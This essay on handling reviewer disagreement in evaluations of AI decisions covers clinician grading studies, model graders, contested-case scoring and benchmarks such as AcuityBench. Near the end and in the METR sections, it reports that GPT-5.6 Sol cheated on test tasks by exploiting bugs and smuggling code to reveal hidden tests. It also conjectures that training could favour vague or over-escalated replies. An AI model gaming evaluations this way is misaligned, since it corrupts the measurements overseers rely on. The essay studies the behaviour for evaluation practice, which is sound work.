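Nothing else the researchers tried predicted disagreement well. A model using surface features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used a numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing. Physicians were no more likely to agree when grading in their own specialty, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

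### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

A smaller study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the role of the individual expert. Three certified psychiatrists graded 360 replies to invented messages about mental health problems, 90 from each of four AI systems, without knowing which system had written which. After practicing together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers then interviewed them for 45 to 60 minutes.

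Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC of a single rating ran from 0.09 to 0.30, against a conventional minimum of 0.40. Five of the eight factors show the range, with each psychiatrist's average rating:

| Factor | ICC | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
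| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues trace the differences to three clinical philosophies. In the interviews, psychiatrist A said they looked first for anything that could hurt the user. B cared most about whether a reply would keep the person engaged and seeking help, and C about whether it suited users from different cultures and circumstances. The researchers argue that these positions are coherent and defensible, that calibration could not remove them, and that an average of the three ratings does not represent the judgment of any of the psychiatrists.

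The evidence for this is strongest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, explaining that a reply could earn a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Neither had overlooked anything, and each would presumably give the same marks again.

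But the written scale also allowed both readings. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 describes one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A reply that recommends professional care and does not overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither level, so the scale doesn't determine its grade. Separate items for the disclaimer and for overstepping would probably have brought A and C much closer together. Someone would still have to decide whether an AI system must always carry a disclaimer, but that is a policy question that graders need not settle for each reply.

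Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Jafari and colleagues report that when psychiatrist A gave a 4 on boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which they interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high where the others scored low. A constant difference in severity is enough to produce a negative alpha. If A had given every reply a 4 and C had given every reply a 2, alpha would have been close to −1, even though neither psychiatrist's scores would have depended on the reply.

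A more serious problem is that the paper contradicts its own printed scale for harm. It states that higher scores mean more potential harm, and it treats C's high scores as a sign that C found the replies both dangerous and therapeutically weak. But on the printed scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed that scale, C rated the replies safer than the other two did, and the paper's description of C is wrong on this point. If C read the scale backwards, 720 of the ratings are mistakes.

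The paper also stresses that the experts disagreed most about the replies where safety matters most. On a five-point scale, the average distance of the three ratings from their mean was 0.60 for messages about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for messages about ADHD. For replies that might reinforce hallucinations, the average was slightly higher than for suicidal thoughts.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it cannot separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. Another psychiatrist who puts safety first might grade quite differently from A. The interviews took place after the grading, when people can give a tidy account of what they did. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once. The researchers acknowledge this last limitation and describe their result as an existence proof that needs repeating with other panels.

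Averaging may also be more meaningful than they suggest. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each of a set of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. The ICC of a single expert was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five measures, much like the psychiatrists'. The ICC of the panel's average was 0.79 to 0.84, though these figures are rough because the panel varied from session to session. Experts whose individual ratings differ this much can still share a view of which sessions are better.

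The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Physicians in HealthBench judged whether a reply met one specific criterion, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy, which leaves more room for a personal standard. The psychiatrists' overall averages (4.19, 3.76 and 3.64) also hide much of the difference between them, because psychiatrist C was the strictest on boundaries but gave the highest marks on harm. The small share of variation attributed to physicians in HealthBench could hide similar habits, and the term for physician and criterion suggests that it does.

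### Rules that are silent or contradict each other

The gap in the boundaries scale affected one factor out of eight, but a model specification, a developer's document setting out how its AI system should behave, has to cover nearly everything a user might ask. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for gaps in such specifications. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Replies from 12 models diverged widely on more than 70,000 of these requests.

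They then tested whether graders could apply the rules. Three model graders each read the whole of OpenAI's specification, in its April 2025 version, along with a request and an OpenAI model's reply, and decided whether the reply complied. Over 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Kappa for the three together was 0.42. The flag rates and the pairwise agreement also show which grader was the stricter one when two of them split:

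| Graders | Same verdict | First one stricter | Second one stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

When Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed, Claude 4 Sonnet was the stricter grader about seven times out of ten, so a difference in standards explains part of the disagreement. But if the only difference had been that o3 was consistently more lenient, they would have disagreed on 12.6% of replies instead of 32.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were about equally strict and still disagreed on 23%.

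Zhang and colleagues read examples of the splits and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversight, though they give no count. In one example, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model writes one. o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less than factual. The specification calls for accuracy, and the two graders disagreed over whether an omission can breach that rule. As with the man who will not leave his disabled wife, rereading the case more carefully would not settle the disagreement.

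In other cases the rules conflict. The specification tells a model to assume that users mean well and also to avoid assisting harm, and for some requests these instructions conflict. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by counting the requests on which all five OpenAI models broke the rules. This happened on 9.7% of the requests where the five models diverged most and on 0.7% of those where they diverged least. Zhang and colleagues reason that if several very different replies all fail, there may be no reply that would pass.

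That is plausible, but five models from the same developer could also all fail on a hard request, because they probably share weaknesses. o3 was both one of the five and one of the graders. The 9.7% figure also requires a majority of the three graders to object, and it rises to 49.4% if one objection is enough. A more direct test would be to ask a person who knows the specification to write a compliant reply. If nobody can, the rules contradict each other on that request.

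### Which errors belong to the model grader?

Evaluators would like to know how much of a model grader's error comes from the task and how much from the model. Xu and colleagues, who separate one-level errors at a boundary from larger, conceptual ones, also divide each type by its source. Two people who had no part in settling the correct answers label a sample using the same instructions as the model, and their error rate stands for the difficulty of the task. If people make a given type of error at a rate H and the model at a rate M, the part of M that the method attributes to the task is

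M × H / (H + M)

and the model is responsible for the rest. If people make boundary errors on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the task accounts for 7.5 points of the model's 30 and the model itself for 22.5.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to four tasks from education research, such as rating how far a teacher's response builds on what a student has said. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four. The part attributed to the model shrank while the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point, which they regard as support for their method.

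The formula would give much the same result whatever caused the errors. If the model's error rate in the example falls from 30% to 20%, the part of the error attributed to the model falls from 22.5 to 13.3 points, but the part attributed to the task only falls from 7.5 to 6.7 because H has not changed. The formula also assigns half of the error to the model when the model errs as often as people do, and it does not account for whether they err on the same items. If they do, the items are probably hard or the correct answers doubtful. If they err on different items, we can learn little about the task from equal error rates.

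The sample was also small, with two graduate students labelling 40 items per task. The method also assumes that the reference answers are right, which is in doubt whenever a case is underdetermined. The distinction between types of error has some independent support, since the students ranked the tasks by how blurred the categories felt, and their rankings matched the types of error they had made.

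### A grader that always agrees with itself

A reviewer who contradicts herself on close cases but not on clear ones gives some evidence of which cases are close. But identical verdicts from repeated runs of a model grader don't show that a case is clear, because the grader may make the same error each time. In the threshold model, suppose a grader estimates the borderline man's risk at 2.2 in 100, when the true figure is 1.9 and the threshold is 2, and its estimates vary by only 0.05 from run to run. It will reject the advice practically every time, because it has almost no occasion noise and its fixed error is larger than the man's distance from the threshold. A hundred identical verdicts would make the case look clear, although careful clinicians divide almost evenly over it.

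*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two model graders with human graders on 300 replies by a very small language model. Each model scored every reply three times from 0 to 100, and nine people scored it once. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34, and LLaMA-3-8B scored the replies 23 points higher than people did. The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so noise in the human scores cannot explain the gap. Both graders are small, old models, and stronger ones may match people better, but consistent scores alone would not show that they do.

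Agreement between different graders can mislead in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three model graders and three people score AI-written legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the model graders and 0.09 among the people, yet each model grader's correlation with the average human score was only between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the model graders share a scoring pattern of their own. That is probably right, but the human scores were so noisy that even a perfect grader could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.48. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three people's scores has a reliability of about 0.23, and the highest expected correlation is the square root of that.

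Some model graders give different verdicts when they judge the same case again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of the cases in one collection, and that graders that were stable when judging a summary's coherence were unstable when judging its fluency. A changed verdict may mean that the case is close or that the grader handles the criterion badly, so it is a reason to examine the case but doesn't show what is wrong. In Yagubyan's experiment with pairs of answers, a grader agreed with itself 86% of the time and with a different grader 76% of the time, so repeated runs of one model understate how much the choice of grader matters.

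Disagreement between different models is more informative. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) called a text clear when two people gave it the same label and ambiguous when they did not, and compared models with a third person. The models agreed much less with that person, and with one another, on the ambiguous texts. Carelessness by one of the first two people would not explain why the models diverged on the same texts, so something in the texts or the instructions probably caused both the people and the models to disagree.

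Models can sometimes flag ambiguous questions when given the option. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and they did so more often when three human annotators had split than when the three had agreed.

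## What should evaluators of AI decisions do with disagreement that persists?

When reviewers disagree about a case, an evaluator needs a procedure for choosing a remedy that fits the cause of the disagreement, and a way to score cases that no remedy resolves.

### A routing procedure

Planted cases, repeat readings and an exchange of reasons supply the evidence for each step. The evaluator should take the steps in this order.

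| What the evaluator finds | Remedy | Verdict on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewers lacked a fact that the AI system had | Restore the fact and ask for new verdicts | The new verdicts |
| 2. A reviewer withdraws her verdict after seeing what she missed | Correct it, and recalibrate her if she also gets clear cases wrong | The corrected verdict |
| 3. A reviewer contradicts her own earlier verdict | Add readings by other reviewers | The average or majority of all readings |
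| 4. Reviewers read the standard differently, or it doesn't cover the case | Amend the standard and judge every affected case again | The verdict under the new wording |
| 5. Competent reviewers hold stable, reasoned, opposite views | Keep the split | "Contested", with votes and reasons |

Evaluators should check for missing facts first, because disagreement caused by a missing fact can look like disagreement with another cause. Clinicians who make different assumptions about the missing fact may seem to hold different values, and rewriting the standard in response would be wasted effort. If the AI system also lacked the fact, deciding without it was part of the task, and the evaluator should leave the gap in the case.

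Evaluators should recalibrate a reviewer using only clear cases, because training her on disputed ones would teach her to guess the organiser's opinion. The evaluator goes through the clear cases she got wrong, gives her a fresh set, and rereads a sample of her earlier verdicts.

Extra readings help most when the true risk is a moderate distance from the threshold. With the earlier threshold of 2 in 100 and standard deviation of 0.4, one estimate for a man whose true risk is 1.6 falls on the correct side 84% of the time, and the average of four independent estimates does so 98% of the time. For the borderline man at 1.9, one estimate falls on the correct side 60% of the time, the average of four 69%, and the average of 16 only 84%. Recording his case as borderline is usually more sensible than collecting 16 readings. Extra readings should come from different clinicians, because averaging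 one clinician's repeated estimates doesn't remove her fixed habits.

When reviewers read a standard differently, the hospital or developer that owns the standard should choose one reading and add the case as an example. Reviewers should then recheck every case the new wording covers, including those with unanimous verdicts. Three clinicians who agreed about an earlier patient's refusal to go to hospital may have done so only because they all shared the view that the new rule rejects. The owner may also leave a question to judgment, such as how much weight a man's duty to his disabled wife deserves, in which case the split stays.

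A case should count as contested only if there are reviewers on both sides who get clear cases right, reach the same verdict when they see the case again, and base their reasons on its facts and on considerations that the standard allows. An evaluator who can't run these checks should record the case as "split, cause unknown".

### Using disagreement between models to repair a rule

An evaluator could use AI models to look for gaps in a standard instead of waiting for reviewers to come across them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this on a codebook, a written set of rules for labelling. Two education experts were sorting what maths tutors say into 29 kinds of teaching move, plus "none". The researchers had six models from six companies apply the experts' early codebook to 6,595 tutor remarks that the experts had not seen.

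The researchers measured the models' disagreement on each remark by the entropy of the votes, scaled to run from 0 when all six agree to 1 when all six differ. A five-to-one vote scores 0.25, and an even three-way split scores 0.61. A model then rewrote the codebook, with or without help from the experts. The researchers tested each version by having the six models use it to label 4,032 other remarks, then comparing the results with labels the experts had agreed on.

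| How the codebook came about | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' early version | 53.4% | |
| Model rewrote it alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited the model's rewrite | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered a model's questions about the disagreements | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months of work | 57.8% | About 300 hours, on the whole project |

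The model could not fix the rules on its own, probably because nothing in a disputed remark shows how the experts would label it. Having the experts check the model's proposals hardly helped. Having them judge disputed remarks themselves and give reasons helped most, and the gain was largest for the labels the models had disagreed about most.

The comparison with six months of work makes the quick method look better than it is, because the experts had already done those six months of work and knew the task thoroughly when they spent the three hours. They also used the three methods in the same order, ending with the labelling of disputed remarks, so practice may explain part of that method's lead. The experiment had no version with randomly chosen remarks, so it doesn't show how much choosing disputed ones contributed. The study covers one project, and He and colleagues warn that the results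 may not carry over to others.

The questions were less effective than the labels but may be more useful for writing rules. Both experts gave them 7 out of 7 for bringing up distinctions they had not considered, compared with an average of 5.5 for labelling. In a review of AI decisions, a good question would be general enough that its answer would settle future cases. For example, two model graders disagreed under OpenAI's specification about the home-school curriculum that left out evolution, and the question for the specification's owner is whether a reply can break the accuracy rule by omission. Comparing models will not reveal a gap that they all fill in the same way, so an evaluator still needs to read some cases on which they agree.

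### Reporting contested cases apart

Suppose three clinicians judge 100 decisions by an AI system and are unanimous on 67. The routing procedure settles 15 of the other 33, which leaves 70 acceptable decisions, 12 unacceptable and 18 contested. The simplest honest report gives all three numbers. The acceptable rate ranges from 70% if every contested decision counts as a failure to 88% if every one counts as a pass.

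Any single figure depends on how evaluators count the 18 cases where the clinicians disagreed. They should report that two of the three clinicians accepted the decision in 12 of those cases, and one of the three did in the other six.

| Treatment of the contested decisions | Acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70% |
| Count each by the share of clinicians who accepted it | 80% |
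| Follow the majority | 82% |
| Leave them out | 85% |
| Count them as passes | 88% |

Leaving contested decisions out of the score rewards a system for having many of them. A second system with 76 acceptable decisions, 20 unacceptable and 4 contested would score 79% by that method, below the first system's 85%. Its range is 76% to 80%, inside the first system's range of 70% to 88%. Someone who can't tolerate doubtful decisions should prefer the second system, and someone who is content with any defensible decision should prefer the first.

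The range from 70% to 88% is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out sampling error. James recommends reporting intervals with measures of agreement, and the same applies here. With 100 decisions, sampling error adds about 9 points below the 70% and 6 above the 88%. With 1,000 decisions, these margins would shrink to about 3 and 2 points, but the 18-point gap would remain. The range also assumes that the 82 settled verdicts are right, which may not be true if the reviewers share a bias.

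METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, faced a similar choice in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On some tasks the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

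| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | |

In this case, people could agree on what the model had done and still be unsure what a cheating attempt reveals about its ability, since the model might or might not have finished the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, just as leaving out contested decisions tends to remove the hard ones. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not have known that another way of counting gave a result more than 20 times as long.

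### Scoring against what reviewers would have chosen

The clinicians discussed so far judged the system's decisions. Evaluators can also ask reviewers to make the decision themselves, without seeing the system's, and compare the two. This gives evaluators more ways to score a case on which reviewers disagree.

One option is to accept any defensible answer. A system's score is then the share of cases where it gives an answer that reviewers accept. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether AI models recognise how urgently a person needs care. Its four levels run from A, for problems that people can watch at home, through B, for those that need an appointment in the coming weeks, and C, for those that need one in the next day or two, to D, for those that need emergency care immediately. Emergency physicians could also choose a label covering two neighbouring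 levels, and 170 cases ended up with such a label.

The 12 models gave an accepted answer on 74% to 91% of these cases, compared with 53% to 85% on clear cases with one correct level. Part of the difference arises because a random guess is right half the time when two of the four levels are accepted, but only a quarter of the time when one is. Accepting either level also hides how often a system chooses the more urgent one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an accepted answer, it chose the more urgent level 75% of the time, compared with 37% for GPT-5-mini. Either choice gets full credit, but the two models would send very different numbers of people to hospital.

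Evaluators who use this method should also decide how many reviewers must choose an answer for it to count as defensible. If five reviewers each independently make the same wrong choice on 5% of clear cases, at least one of them will make it on 23% of those cases, but at least two will on only 2%. Requiring two reviewers therefore excludes most isolated mistakes, but it also excludes some careful minority views.

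Another method compares the system's answers with the whole distribution of verdicts. For ordered levels, the usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose 40% of physicians choose B, 40% choose C and 20% choose D, while the system always answers C. The share of answers at B or below is 40% for the physicians and 0% for the system, a gap of 0.4. The share at C or below is 80% for the physicians and 100% for the system, a gap of 0.2. The distance is the sum of these gaps, 0.6 levels.

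This shows whether a system's uncertainty resembles the experts', but a perfect score is not always desirable. A system that matched the physicians exactly would send two in every ten identical patients to the emergency department and tell four others to wait weeks. It would be better for the system to treat identical patients alike and, when asked, predict how physicians' decisions would split.

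A further method averages the system's accuracy over the answers that could plausibly be true. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, for photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists had each listed possible diagnoses. Instead of merging the lists into one answer, they used a statistical model to estimate how plausible each diagnosis was, given the lists and an assumed reliability of the dermatologists. In simplified form,

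adjusted accuracy = average over cases of P(the system's answer is the true one, given the ratings)

They found that many of the images had substantially uncertain answers, and that the usual single-answer scoring greatly overstated accuracy.

How much confidence a majority vote deserves depends heavily on how reliable the reviewers are assumed to be. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and reviewers split two to one, the majority's answer is 90% likely to be correct when each reviewer is right 90% of the time, but only 60% likely when each is right 60% of the time. The ratings alone may not show which figure is closer to the truth.

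The method can also make a result look too certain. Suppose each contested decision among the 100 is acceptable with a probability equal to the share of clinicians who accepted it. The average is 80%, and if the 18 contested decisions are independent, the plausible range is about 76% to 84%. But if all 18 are refusals of hospital that depend on the same open question, one ruling would settle them together, and the rate would move much closer to 70% or 88%. Averaging over plausible truths suits skin conditions, where the patient has a particular disease that the photograph doesn't reveal, but not underdetermined cases, which have no hidden truth to average over.

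### How AcuityBench marks a case as ambiguous

AcuityBench also includes 217 cases that it treats as ambiguous. Twenty emergency physicians rated 667 cases, usually with five physicians per case, without seeing each other's answers. Linzmayer and colleagues numbered the acuity levels 1 to 4. For each case, they squared the difference between each pair of ratings and averaged the squares. If a rating covered two levels, they used the level closer to the other physician's rating. They classified a case as ambiguous if its average was above 0.75.

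| Five physicians' ratings | Average squared gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, D, D | 0.6 | Consensus |
| B, C, C, C, D | 1.0 | Ambiguous |
| A, C, C, C, C | 1.6 | Ambiguous |

Five physicians who split three to two over whether somebody should go to the emergency department immediately have therefore reached "consensus", because no split between two neighbouring levels can exceed 0.75. The rule identifies wide disagreement, which may be a reasonable priority, but it leaves many close calls in the set the researchers use to measure accuracy.

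The last row shows a more serious weakness, since a single physician who misreads a case can make it ambiguous. If the physicians would otherwise have agreed on every case, but each misrated 7.6% of the cases by two levels, about 217 of the 667 cases would be classed as ambiguous. The physicians rated each case once, and the paper describes no step for rereading a case or withdrawing a rating. Under the routing procedure, their disagreements therefore count as splits of unknown cause.

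Lapses are unlikely to explain most of the 217 cases. If they did, four of the five ratings would usually match, and the physicians' ratings rarely did. But a lapse can also push a mildly divided case past the threshold, so nobody can say how many of the 217 would still pass it if they were rated again.

The models matched the physicians poorly on these cases. Each model answered five times, and the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the physicians' was 0.82 to 0.96 levels. Some of that distance is due to chance. If half of all physicians would choose B and half D, two panels of five drawn from them would differ by about 0.5 levels on average. The mismatch is clearer in the pooled answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put more than half their weight on one level in 91% of the ambiguous cases. The physicians agreed to a similar degree in 8%. The pooled answers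 also leaned towards more urgent care than the physicians' answers, by about a third of a level.

For 20 cases on which the ratings ranged from home to the emergency department, GPT-5.4 described what the disagreement was about. An emergency physician from outside the panel rated each description 4 or 5 out of 5, yet chose the same level of care as GPT-5.4 in only 10 cases. In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. Both said the right choice depended on whether the pupils had been unequal before, but the physician chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose home. A good response to such a message would include that question, which an evaluator who compared only the levels would miss. The evidence comes from one physician and few cases, and the prompt had asked GPT-5.4 to say what information would resolve the disagreement.

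Evaluators should be careful about showing model graders how the experts voted. The researchers took 40 cases on which physicians had agreed unanimously, half of them emergencies, and gave them to GPT-5.4 with made-up split ratings. The model chose the physicians' agreed level on 18 of the 20 home-care cases but downgraded six of the 20 emergencies. The researchers did not report its answers to the same cases without the made-up ratings, so some of these errors may have other causes.

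### Separating the label from the action

The label reviewers give a decision can differ from the action a developer or hospital takes on decisions of that kind. When reviewers are divided and the possible harm is grave, a developer can have its system refuse a request or pass it to a human clinician. Reviewers still label the decision "contested", and nobody trains the system or marks it down as if it had made a proven error.

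Combining the two distorts the measurements. When a model's five answers tied, AcuityBench recorded the more urgent level, following the clinical convention of leaning towards caution. That convention is sensible for treating patients, but using it to label a model counts some hesitation as over-caution.

The action should depend on the estimated risk rather than on how many reviewers favour each option. Suppose three clinicians put a patient's risk of a dangerous heart problem at 1%, 1.5% and 8%, and the threshold for sending the patient to hospital is 2%. Two of them would advise staying home, but the average estimate is 3.5%, so hospital is the safer choice unless the 8% turns out to be a mistake.

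Caution can also do harm. A threshold of 2 in 100 already implies that missing a dangerous heart problem is 49 times as bad as sending somebody to hospital needlessly, because at that ratio a 2% chance of the first harm balances a 98% chance of the second. A developer who also sends every contested case to hospital has lowered the threshold in practice and should defend the lower figure openly. Such a policy would achieve nothing for the man who won't leave his disabled wife. It would be more useful to pass him to a clinician who can help him arrange care for her.

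METR reached a judgment about GPT-5.6 Sol without settling whether its time horizon was 11 or 270 hours. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment is only as reliable as the evidence behind it.

### Objections to keeping a split

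Careless reviewers and developers of faulty systems can both use "ambiguous" as an excuse. The routing procedure catches careless reviewers fairly well, because a reviewer has to pass clear cases and repeat her verdict before her dissent counts. It is poor at catching a reviewer who is consistently wrong. A clinician who firmly believes something that medicine abandoned ten years ago will repeat her verdict, give reasons and do well on most planted cases. Only someone who checks her reasons against current evidence will find the mistake.

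Looking for ambiguity only among an AI system's apparent mistakes will nearly always favour the system. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, a haematologist reviewed the 115 questions on which the system and the experts disagreed, and found both answers defensible on 39 of them. Crediting the system for all 39 would raise its score by up to 8 percentage points. Nobody examined the other 354 questions in the same way, although some of the answers on which the system and the experts agreed may also have been doubtful or wrong.

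Evaluators should settle which cases are contested before anyone sees the system's answer, or have reviewers examine matches and mismatches without knowing which are which. They should also report how serious the errors are. In the myeloma study, the system erred about as often as the experts disagreed with each other (12.2% and 13.6% of questions), but 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements.

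Critics may also worry that keeping a split can preserve prejudice. Suppose one reviewer regularly accepts playing down chest pain in women. Her view may be stable and backed by respectable reasons, but if the standard rules out treating women's symptoms as less credible, those reasons fail the test for a contested case. An evaluator can look for such a habit by giving half of the reviewers the same case with the patient's sex changed. This check is weak in practice, because the evaluator must first suspect the particular prejudice, and because a prejudice shared by the whole panel produces no split. Following the majority wouldn't solve the problem, since the dissenter may be the only person who has noticed the prejudice. Widening the panel is a better safeguard. AcuityBench's 20 physicians were all specialists in emergency medicine, 17 of them in city emergency departments, and Linzmayer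 and colleagues acknowledge that other specialists might set the thresholds differently.

A system might also learn to make decisions that reviewers disagree about. If contested decisions count as passes, training will favour vague replies that reviewers can't clearly fail. Suppose the system with 70 acceptable, 12 unacceptable and 18 contested decisions shifts to 72, 4 and 24 after training. Its score rises from 88% to 96% if contested decisions pass, but only from 70% to 72% if they don't. This is a conjecture about contested cases, but systems do exploit weaknesses in how people score them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had smuggled code into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and detected cheating in this model more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

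Evaluators can best guard against vague replies by having reviewers decide which answers are defensible before they see the system's reply, so that a vague reply cannot change whether the case counts as contested. Where reviewers must judge the reply itself, the evaluator can track the share of contested cases and investigate when it rises. This safeguard is weaker because the share may also rise when the system starts to receive harder requests. Developers who let a system escalate contested cases without penalty should penalise it for escalating clear ones, or it may learn to escalate everything.

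Finally, these extra readings cost money. For the 100 decisions, three clinicians give 300 first readings. Ten planted cases and ten repeats for each clinician add 60, a second look at the 33 splits adds 99, and seven more reviewers for the 18 contested cases would add 126. The total is 585, nearly twice the original number, though a second look takes less time than a first reading. He and colleagues used three hours per expert, which suggests that a little expert time can achieve a lot when the cases are well chosen, but their experts had already spent months on the task.

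Many of the extra readings are unnecessary. If a hospital requires 60% of decisions to be acceptable, a range of 70% to 88% already meets the requirement, apart from sampling error, and the hospital can stop there. If it requires 80%, the 18 contested decisions determine the result, so the money should go to checking them. This doesn't help a small project that can't pay for any checks. Its evaluator can only report the disagreement without explaining its cause.
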